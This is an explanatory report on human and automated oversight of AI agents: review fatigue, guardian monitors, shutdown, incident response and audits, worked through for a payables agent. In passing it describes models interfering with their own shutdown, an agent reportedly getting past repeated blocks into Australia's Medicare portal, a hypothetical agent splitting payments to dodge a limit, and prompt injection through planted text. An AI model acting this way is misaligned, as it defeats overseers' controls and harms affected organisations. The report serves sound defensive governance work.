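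*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

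Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

The remaining human reviews also included comments less often. The share of all pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a reviewer approved without comment stayed at about 50 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving more without comment.

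He and colleagues measured the effect of AI on output by comparing each developer before and after adoption with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. The review figures have no such comparison group, so they do not isolate the cause of the decline. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the decline resulted from a management decision. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully.

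The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects that take longer to appear. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary, at least for code that automated tests also check, but payments have no equivalent test unless the firm builds one.

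Public code repositories show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, though maintainers may have read some of them without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates in the repositories of 224 organisations. Someone other than the submitter reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

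That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was only about 50 per cent for the same group in early 2024, before the detection methods found any AI-written pull requests. The volume that one person produces may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote the code, which would be a problem for a firm that plans to have one employee direct twenty agents.

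### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is another name for the consent fatigue that NIST warns about. Anthropic has published the most data on it, from its coding agent, Claude Code, whose users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

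Anthropic used this result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a clerk handling the firm's money would probably do better. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss because the stakes stayed the same, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The manufacturer should at least not assume that its clerk will be as alert at the two-hundredth payment as at the tenth.

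People also avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rises to over 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops or the user steps in.)

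Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither reason shows that users would catch a harmful action. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

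Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, but the evidence on fatigue supports it. Approval may still be useful for a small number of serious actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. If the same share applied to the company with 40 agents, requiring approval only for those actions would produce 64 requests an hour and need a little over three reviewers. The estimate is rough because Anthropic had its own model classify the calls, and almost half came from software engineering.

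#### Helping the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. For example, a clerk hired after an agent took over invoice matching may never learn which suppliers send odd bills, which earlier clerks learned by matching invoices by hand.

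A position paper recommends that developers add deliberate friction at important moments, and that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. It does not test whether these measures work with agents. Most would cost the manufacturer little. For instance, the clerk could stay in practice by processing one day's invoices by hand each month.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. To counter this, the manufacturer's approval screen for large payments could show the scan first and have the clerk type in the total before the agent's figure appears. A clerk who typed 1,850 would immediately see that it did not match the agent's 18,500. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so the manufacturer should reserve it for payments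 it could not afford to lose.

The manufacturer can also test the clerk by adding 20 known errors to the approval queue each month and setting the software to discard any the clerk approves. If the clerk catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent, but that is precise enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from the testers in Anthropic's study.

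### Guardian monitors

A guardian monitor is an AI system that watches another agent's actions and blocks or flags the bad ones. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley group suggests using such monitors as a first line of defence where the stakes are lower. They can read every action without fatigue. In Anthropic's study, the company's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did no worse in longer sessions.

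According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check first uses simple rules to let harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead. A fast filter looks at the rest and errs on the side of blocking, and a slower step reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The slower step reduced false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, the rate in the last row of the table above.

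The second step also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that the check missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the full check missed 5.7 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is probably more relevant to a firm because it comes from real mistakes by agents.

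#### Shared errors

A guardian built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. The number of harmful actions that get through is the number the agent attempts times the share of those that the guardian misses. In the example with 8 harmful actions an hour, a guardian that misses 10 per cent lets through 0.8 an hour. One that shares many of the agent's blind spots and misses half lets through 4, even though it may still score 90 per cent on a general test. Firms should therefore test a guardian on their own agent's past mistakes.

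Anthropic's results suggest that people and monitors can also share blind spots. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been unrelated to the monitor's, but they caught only 6. Blocking every command that either the testers or the monitor flagged would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the monitor alone, so putting a tired reviewer behind the monitor would have added very little.

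Limiting the guardian's inputs can make it more independent. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the tools' output, where an outsider could plant instructions. As a result, it lacks some of the facts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

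The manufacturer would face the same trade-off. A guardian that receives only the request to pay $18,500 and the purchase order for $18,600 would not detect a problem. If it also reads the scan, it can catch the error, but hidden text in the scan could mislead both it and the agent. The comparison with the warehouse's delivery records avoids both problems because it uses different evidence and contains no text from outsiders. A fixed check like this, where possible, is usually better than a second model.

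Guardians can also displace the people they are supposed to help. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review partly replaced human review instead of adding to it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which includes a survey of 2,590 developers, found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The survey can't show that AI review failed to help, because teams with the worst backlogs may have been the most likely to adopt it.

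Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight can feed back into training. If the manufacturer trained its guardian on the clerk's past approvals, the guardian would learn to approve whatever the clerk had approved without reading.

For high-stakes actions, Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to live systems, and the Berkeley group also reserves those decisions for people. The evidence on fatigue is consistent with this advice and suggests that a guardian is most useful when it handles routine requests and leaves people a short list they have time to read.

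### The European oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that processes invoices is probably not high-risk unless it also assesses someone's creditworthiness. But if the manufacturer bought an agent to rank job candidates, Article 14 would apply to it.

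Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the Act requires a person to be able to override the system, not to be present for every action. The law therefore leaves room for supervision and for human approval of selected actions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with the necessary authority.

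*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can feasibly halt or reverse its actions. People would struggle to follow an agent that takes 200 actions an hour, and a bank transfer may not be feasible to reverse. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. It also notes that overseers can override a system that is right.

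The duty to stay alert to automation bias is the hardest to meet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. These trained clinicians had far more time for each case than the 45 seconds an understaffed review team would have.

A provider can give the overseer a clear interface, a warning about bias and a stop button, and still not know whether the overseer would catch a mistake. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until late 2027 only contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real. A firm buying a recruitment agent could therefore ask the vendor what share of planted errors reviewers caught during a normal working day, and how many cases each reviewer handled.

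## Monitoring, shutdown and incident response

A clerk with 200 payments to approve will miss some errors, and an agent can go wrong between reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft therefore proposes five runtime measures, which software tracks while the agent is working. The table applies them to the payables agent, assuming 1,000 invoices a month. The normal values are invented.

| Runtime measure | Normal for the payables agent | A change worth investigating |
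|---|---|---|
| Action rate | Ten calls per invoice | Thirty calls per invoice |
| Requests for more access | One a month | Several in a day |
| Calls across boundaries | The bank and suppliers' email | Payroll, or an unknown address |
| Delegation depth | One level, from the main agent to its two sub-agents | A sub-agent calls another agent |
| Exceptions | The agent sends 5 per cent of invoices to the clerk | Half as many, or twice as many |

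These counts mean little without a baseline, which is a record of the agent's normal behaviour made at deployment. The agent makes about 480 calls on an average working day but perhaps 1,500 at the end of the month, so an alarm set at twice the daily average would sound every month, and somebody would eventually switch it off. Calls per invoice don't depend on how busy the day is, but they wouldn't reveal a fraudster sending 5,000 fake invoices, because the agent would still make ten calls for each. The manufacturer should therefore track both measures and use a separate month-end baseline for the daily total.

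None of the five measures would have changed when the agent paid $18,500 on an invoice for $1,850. It made the usual number of calls, asked for no new access and sent nothing to the clerk. The measures are much better at catching an agent that has found a forgotten credential, started looping or begun to create helpers. The firm still needs the comparison with the warehouse's delivery records to catch wrong amounts.

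### Drift and legitimate change

Behavioural drift is a gradual departure from the baseline. Suppose the agent sends 50 of 1,000 invoices to the clerk in its first month, and the number then falls by four every month. A difference of up to seven is ordinary chance, so a manager who compares each month with the one before will see nothing unusual. After six months the agent sends only 26, and a manager who compares that with the original 50 will see the change.

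The change may be harmless. If the manufacturer's regular suppliers have moved to a web form, fewer invoices are hard to read and the clerk should see fewer of them. But the agent may also have started to accept poorer matches. The Alliance wants firms to tell drift from legitimate change, and they can't do that from the count of exceptions alone.

The manufacturer can tell whether the invoices or the agent has changed by keeping a few hundred old invoices with known correct outcomes and running the agent on them again. If it handles them as it did at deployment, the incoming invoices have changed. If it now accepts matches it used to refuse, the agent has changed, perhaps because the vendor updated the model. The firm should also check its own change log, since a new tool or spending limit will shift several of the measures on the same day, whereas drift is slow.

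After a legitimate change, the firm needs a new baseline. Someone with authority over the agent should approve it and record the reason, because a firm that resets the baseline just to stop alarms will eventually treat drift as normal.

### Automatic containment

The Alliance argues for containing an agent automatically, mostly for speed. If the payables agent pays 200 invoices an hour at month-end and the clerk takes 15 minutes to answer an alert, the agent makes another 50 payments in the meantime.

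False alarms are less of a problem for automatic pauses than for human reviewers. If a two-hour pause in payments costs the manufacturer $200 in late fees and staff time, and a pause during a real fault saves $10,000 on average, pausing is worthwhile when more than 2 per cent of alarms are real. Software also pauses the agent every time, however many earlier alarms were false. But a person should decide when to resume, so a firm with dozens of pauses a day would again be relying on tired reviewers.

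Some agents are dangerous to stop. One that balances a power grid, for example, should not be switched off automatically unless something else can take over. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, warns that existing incident frameworks do not deal well with AI systems whose reasoning nobody can observe, so an organisation that can't tell how far a problem extends may suspend far more than it needs to. The institute proposes assessing whether operators can see what a system is doing and whether they can contain it.

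### Shutdown in the Berkeley profile

The Berkeley group's guidance on shutdown falls under Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4. According to the Stanford Law School post, the group recommends emergency automated shutdowns when an agent breaches a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards that keep an agent from getting around a shutdown. The guidance also provides for partial and full shutdowns and an inquiry before the agent restarts.

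For the manufacturer, a partial shutdown could mean cutting off the agent's access to the bank while it continues to read invoices and prepare a list for the clerk. This read-only arrangement keeps most of the agent's usefulness. A full shutdown stops everything. If the firm suspects that a planted instruction has reached the agent, it should choose a full shutdown, because an agent without bank access can still email suppliers.

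Manual shutdown is a last resort. It has to work when automatic shutdown has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the same software. For example, the head of finance could phone the bank and have it suspend the agent's access. That works only if the bank has agreed to this beforehand and somebody has the number.

Tests have found that AI models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown. A firm should therefore put an agent's off switch in systems that the agent has no permission to change, such as the bank interface, rather than rely on telling the agent to stop.

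### Stopping the parent agent with a payment in progress

The Stanford post objects that the group treats shutdown as stopping a single agent. An agent may already have handed tasks to other agents, given them API keys and started parallel work. Stopping the parent does not cancel those tasks, revoke the keys or end the parallel work.

Suppose the manufacturer stops its main agent while the invoice reader is halfway through a scan and the supplier checker is looking up an address. The bank interface has just accepted an $18,500 payment.

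| What is still running | What happens after the main agent stops | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | It finishes the scan and has no agent to report to | Stop it, though it can do little harm |
| Supplier checker | The same | The same, unless payroll also uses it |
| Payment at the bank | The bank sends the money | Ask the bank to cancel it |
| Payments scheduled for tomorrow | The bank sends them tomorrow | Cancel or confirm each one |
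| Ledger | It may show payments that never left, or miss some that did | Compare it with the bank's record |

The Stanford author's objection applies much more to the payment than to the sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own narrow permissions, so a reader left running after its parent has stopped can only produce figures that nobody uses. If the firm had given all three agents the same key, that reader could keep paying suppliers, and the objection would hold in full.

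The remedy is to withdraw the agent's authority as well as stop the program. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop reached a similar view. They wanted more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on what an agent is authorised to do, because isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and services. The manufacturer should first block the main agent's access to the bank interface, then stop the main agent and its sub-agents.

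Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop its payments immediately. If its access token for the bank lasts 15 minutes and the interface only checks whether the token has expired, the agent's software can make another 50 payments at month-end speed after the firm revokes its credentials. The interface needs to check each request against a list of revoked tokens.

The Stanford author proposes a stop switch that records the agent's state, a control that reverses the agent's changes and isolates it, and limits on how often it acts and how much it spends. Reversing changes would not bring back a bank transfer. The limits are more useful for payments because they reduce what can be in progress at any moment.

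How abruptly the firm should stop an agent depends on the reason. If the agent is misreading a redesigned invoice, the firm can let it finish the current payment so that the bank's records and the ledger match. If the firm suspects an attack, it should cut off the agent immediately and reconcile the records afterward.

Firms can test all this in advance. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation checks that an agent told to stop has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The drill has to cover agents working as a team. The manufacturer could run one with its dummy bank, stopping the main agent in the middle of a payment and then searching the logs for any later calls. The article recommends giving agents no access to systems until they pass. That is sensible for power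 stations and armies, but probably stricter than a firm needs for an agent that only reads data.

### Decommissioning

The Alliance's draft also covers decommissioning, the permanent retirement of an agent. This step is easy to neglect because nothing seems to be wrong. When someone switches off an agent that is no longer useful, its logins can be left in place.

To retire the payables agent, the manufacturer would have to cancel the agent's credentials, including any refresh token, and the invoice reader's credentials. It would keep the supplier checker if payroll still uses it, but remove the permissions that served the payables work. It would also have to cancel or reassign scheduled payments, hand open disputes to a person, redirect the inbox that suppliers write to, and remove anything that starts the agent automatically, such as a monthly timer. It should keep the logs for as long as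 the auditors need them, and delete the agent's stored memory unless someone has a reason to keep the supplier details in it.

As a last step, the firm can check that the agent is fully shut down by keeping its cancelled identity on a watch list. If a request under that identity arrives two months later, either someone missed a copy of the agent or a thief has its old key.

### The ten practices of October 2026

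NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices on 16 October, grouped into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restart |
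| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public |

#### Prepare

Much of the first practice, such as least privilege, overlaps with the rules on delegated authority. The agencies add single-use infrastructure, which an organisation discards after a run so that an agent cannot leave notes for the next one. They also recommend a strict list of network addresses that agents may reach, and a written policy, enforced by software, on how the organisation will respond to particular events. Organisations should design their controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

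The second practice covers severity scores, drills, a way for outsiders to report incidents, and independent auditors. The agencies also want a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment. According to the National Law Review, one assessment may cover several runs, and work should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk.

#### Detect

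Organisations should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and block agents' access to the monitors and logs. The agencies suggest planting canaries, decoys such as a fake password that no agent has a legitimate reason to access. The manufacturer could add a fictitious supplier to its supplier file, and any payment to that supplier would reliably signal a problem.

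The fourth practice addresses the risk that planted instructions could target the monitor, and the agencies recommend attacking the monitors in tests. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, a French account, reports that the agencies also advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, which would reduce the errors that a monitor shares with the agent.

Few developers seem to have much human monitoring to fall back on. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone. Where people can't read all the data, fixed controls that don't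 depend on anyone reading it, such as the network list, are the obvious way to supplement AI monitoring.

#### Respond

When an agent misbehaves, the organisation should automatically stop the affected run, and may also need to pause similar agents. It should then revoke any credentials the agent used, rebuild the environments it compromised and look for backdoors it may have left. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that shutdown policies should also cover monitors that fail or are tampered with. So if the manufacturer's nightly comparison stops running, payments should wait until it works again.

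Investigators need evidence, including logs that nobody can alter and records of the actions that the controls rejected. The agencies want people to verify the key facts and models from outside the agent's family to cross-check them. The National Law Review says that keeping these records may conflict with a firm's rules on privacy and deleting old data, and advises lawyers to settle the conflict before an incident.

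#### Recover

The agencies give much more specific guidance on restarting after an incident than the Berkeley group, which calls for an inquiry first. They say an organisation should rebuild from versions it has verified, fix whatever the agent exploited, and check that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. Someone should then record the decision to resume and the remaining risk.

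The replay is the most useful item for the manufacturer. After the $18,500 payment, the firm could set a limit of $4,000 for that supplier, run the same invoice through the dummy bank and see whether the limit blocks the payment. This takes a few minutes and guards against the common mistake of adding a control that would not have helped.

One recommendation, for developers only, is that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour that led to it or teach the model to hide that behaviour better.

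#### Report

Organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should meet their legal duties to report to government, then voluntarily send details to the NIST and NSA centres for AI. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public as early as feasible. The agencies want near-misses reported to government too.

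The National Law Review expects the practices to become a standard for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, so firms that only deploy agents have reason to read them too.

### What counts as an SI control incident

The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. Those policies may be implicit. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

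"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is therefore following an attacker's instructions, and the agencies do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident.

| What the payables agent does | How it would probably count |
|---|---|
| Misreads $1,850 as $18,500 and pays | Neither kind of incident, because it made an error within its task |
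| Splits a $60,000 invoice into three payments to get around its $20,000 limit, unprompted | Control incident |
| Tries, unprompted, to pay an unapproved account, and the bank interface refuses | Near-miss |
| Pays a fraudster because of a sentence in an email | Cybersecurity incident |

The exclusion makes sense because the two kinds of incident need different responses. After a prompt injection, the firm has to close the route by which the text got in. The split payments involved no outsider, so the firm has to ask why the agent treated the limit as an obstacle. Developers could also learn very little from a combined count about how often agents exceed their bounds unprompted.

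In the first hour, though, nobody knows whether the agent acted on its own or an attacker directed it. An unexplained payment looks the same in the bank's record whether the agent came up with it or followed an email, so the firm should contain both kinds of incident identically and classify them afterwards. A developer also has a reason to blame an attacker, since a control incident reflects worse on its model. The independent auditors should check that classification in particular.

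### NIST's plans for incident guidance

Existing guidance is least useful for the most ordinary failure in the table, the $18,500 payment. NIST has begun to address it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, published on 2 November, which summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities.

MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. NIST is also considering a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The misread invoice would fall under Part B.

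Other plans include a community of interest to exchange lessons; a task group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents; and work on how organisations should log what AI systems do. The logging work could lead to changes in SP 800-92, NIST's guidance on managing logs. MeriTalk notes that the plans have no deadlines.

According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants also said that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system may respond differently to the same conditions. For the manufacturer, that makes it worth storing the scan, the reader's output and the model version for each payment, because rerunning the invoice might produce the correct $1,850 even if the original run misread it. Participants wanted contracts to specify when a vendor must report an incident and who is responsible for what.

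### Outside parties and the Medicare portal

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the October practices leave the victims exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, a security company with an interest in selling help to such victims. But the question is fair, and a case from Australia can help test it.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending and, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, found a way around repeated blocks. The portal holds aggregated figures, not individual medical records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent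 Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that, according to the authorities, the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The company says it became aware of the breach in August, during a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. By that account, it took 44 to 74 days to notice the breach and another 10 to 40 to report it to the government. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the notice went to the public mailbox of Services Australia, which runs the portal, and that the agency reported the matter to the national cyber security centre on 15 September.

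The practices came out a month after that email, so OpenAI could not have followed them. If it had, the Detect stage would probably have helped the Australians most. A list of permitted addresses might not have kept the agent out, since the portal is a public website that a researcher would have good reason to visit. But a count of exceptions should pick up an agent that meets repeated refusals and then succeeds, and an alert in June would have removed most of the delay.

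The agencies did consider the victims, since the eighth practice deals directly with the rest of the delay. But as the National Law Review describes it, the practice has no deadline. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. OpenAI took at least ten days from the time it knew, and a company following a voluntary practice without a deadline could take just as long.

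Parnes's objection to the definition is stronger. A control incident involves controls "imposed by the operator", but the blocks that the agent evaded belonged to Services Australia. The case would still qualify if OpenAI's implicit policies forbade breaking into other people's websites, as they surely did. But because the definition depends on the developer's rules, the same evasion would not be a control incident if the operator had told the agent to do it.

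The practices also give Services Australia very little to do. Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays in Canberra as well. An organisation in that position needs ordinary security monitoring and a contact address that somebody reads. The manufacturer needs the same, because the next message about an agent in its systems may come from an unfamiliar company and may arrive in the inbox that its payables agent processes.

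## Turning a profile into requirements that can be checked

A manufacturer could adopt every recommendation in the Berkeley profile and still be unable to prove to an insurer that its accounts payable agent is under control, because profiles mostly describe outcomes. To check an outcome, an auditor also needs a control (a specific measure intended to produce that outcome) and evidence that the control works.

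| Outcome | Control | Evidence that the control exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only approved suppliers | The bank interface refuses other accounts | The interface's current settings | A test payment to an unlisted account fails |
| A person reviews unusual payments | Software holds payments above a supplier's limit for the clerk | The limits in the live software | The clerk catches most planted errors |
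| The firm can stop the agent quickly | The head of finance can have the bank block it | A written agreement with the bank | In the last drill, the agent made no calls after the block |

The last two columns are easy to confuse, and many documents include neither. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft about agents at banks, suggests labelling every statement about an agent with its source. The labels distinguish statements that someone measured, checked against the live settings, took from a signed document or vouched for, and statements that have no source. The draft gives the example of a policy that grants an agent read-only access while the agent's login can also write. An auditor who read only the policy would miss the write access and pass the agent.

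Critics complain that the AI RMF contains no metrics or thresholds and does not specify what evidence firms should provide, so a firm can comply with it without anyone knowing whether a particular agent is reliable. These gaps follow from NIST's decision to state outcomes and leave the means open. For now, firms have to define the metrics, thresholds and evidence themselves.

### An audit test for traceability

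The Berkeley group's advice on activity logs and agent identifiers, as PPC Land reports it, comes close to requiring that every action be traceable to a responsible person. But an identifier may lead only to a corporation, which leaves the responsible person unknown.

The manufacturer could require that, for any action the payables agent took in the past year, an auditor be able to find out from stored records within one working day which agent acted, who granted the permission it used, and which employee could have withdrawn that permission on the date of the action.

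The agent makes about 3,000 payments a quarter. The auditor draws 60 of them at random from the bank's statement, because the agent's log may be missing some. The auditor then draws 20 log entries and checks them against the bank's records and the ledger to find entries for actions that never happened. Another 20 items come from the agent's outgoing emails, because the requirement covers more than payments. A random sample will probably miss the days just after a change, so the auditor also checks the first few payments after each new model, new permission or change of responsible employee.

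| Records examined | Question | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement and agent's log | Does the payment have a log entry? | No entry |
| Login that made the payment | Did the agent act under its own identity? | The clerk's login, or a key that several agents share |
| Messages between the agents | Which output of the invoice reader did the main agent use? | Nobody can tell |
| Accountability register | Who granted the permission, and was it still valid? | No entry, or an expired one |
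| Staff records | Could the named employee change the permission that day? | Someone who had left or lacked the power |
| Settings of the log | Could the agent have edited the log? | Yes |

The firm should finalize this list before the auditor starts. Otherwise, it can dismiss a missing entry as "a known logging issue" after somebody finds it.

If a single payment went out under a shared key, every payment made with that key has the same fault, so finding one is enough. For scattered failures, such as missing log entries, the number of failures matters. If none of the 60 sampled payments fails, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 5 per cent, which could still mean nearly 150 failures a quarter. Getting the figure below 1 per cent would take about 300 payments without a failure. But software can match all 3,000 payments to log entries in minutes,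 so the auditor needs the sample only for questions that take judgement, such as whether the named employee had the authority.

The $18,500 payment on an invoice for $1,850 would pass this test, because every record of it is in order. From a pass, the manufacturer learns whom to ask about a payment, but not whether the payment was right or whether the person named ever looks at what the agent does.

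Sharma and Shah (2026) also warn in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, citing earlier research, that ordinary traces can record every call without showing which delegation each action fell under. Suppose the head of finance authorises the regular payment run, and a deputy authorises a second, urgent run the same afternoon. If the log names only the agent, nobody can tell which of them is responsible for a given payment. Sharma and Shah would attach a delegation identifier to each call. Their architecture is only a draft proposal, but the manufacturer could adopt the identifier without the rest.

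### How specific a profile should be

The Stanford Law School post argues that the Berkeley profile identifies risks thoroughly but lacks controls specific enough to deal with them, and it proposes 48 controls to fill this gap. One of them, the Safe-Action Filter, allows only actions on an approved list. Another, the Shadow-Mode Pre-Execution Check, has the agent do a dry run of an action and blocks the action if the result differs from what the firm approved. An auditor can test either control by attempting a forbidden action.

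The criticism is fair to a degree. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley group wants governance to scale with an agent's degree of agency, and almost any arrangement could satisfy that. But some of the author's own controls are similarly vague. The list calls for human approval of specified actions above "defined risk thresholds", which the firm still has to define. For the payables agent, the clerk would have payments to review at a threshold of $5,000 but none at $5 million.

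There is also a good case for keeping a voluntary profile general. The same document has to serve a hospital, a power company and a shop with five employees, and a control that suits one may be impossible for another. A detailed list may lead some firms to ignore the whole document because they can't meet it, and others to install an approval gate and record that they have one without ever checking whether the approver reads the requests.

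Detailed lists also go out of date. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out that many tools do the same job and a single tool can do many, and they expect controls written tool by tool to become obsolete, inconsistent and too restrictive. Their Agentic Risk and Capability framework derives controls from what an agent can do. A team lists its agent's capabilities, such as running code or carrying out business transactions, and looks up the risks of each in a register. The draft register has 46 risks and 88 controls. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

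For an agent that carries out business transactions, one listed risk is a transaction outside its approved limits. These controls bear on it:

| Control | Level in the framework |
|---|---|
| The user confirms each transaction before it goes ahead | Standard: adopt or adapt |
| The agent only proposes transactions, and separate software carries them out | Standard: adopt or adapt |
| Someone confirms through a second channel when warning signs appear | Best practice, for high-risk systems |
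| Software screens proposed transactions for fraud | Best practice, for high-risk systems |

A third level, cardinal, is for controls that a firm must adopt exactly as written. The manufacturer already has the second control in its bank interface. It would do well to adapt the first, so that the clerk confirms only large or unusual payments. The misread invoice doesn't fall under this risk, since the payment was within the agent's limits, so the team would have to look under unreliable models or cascading errors.

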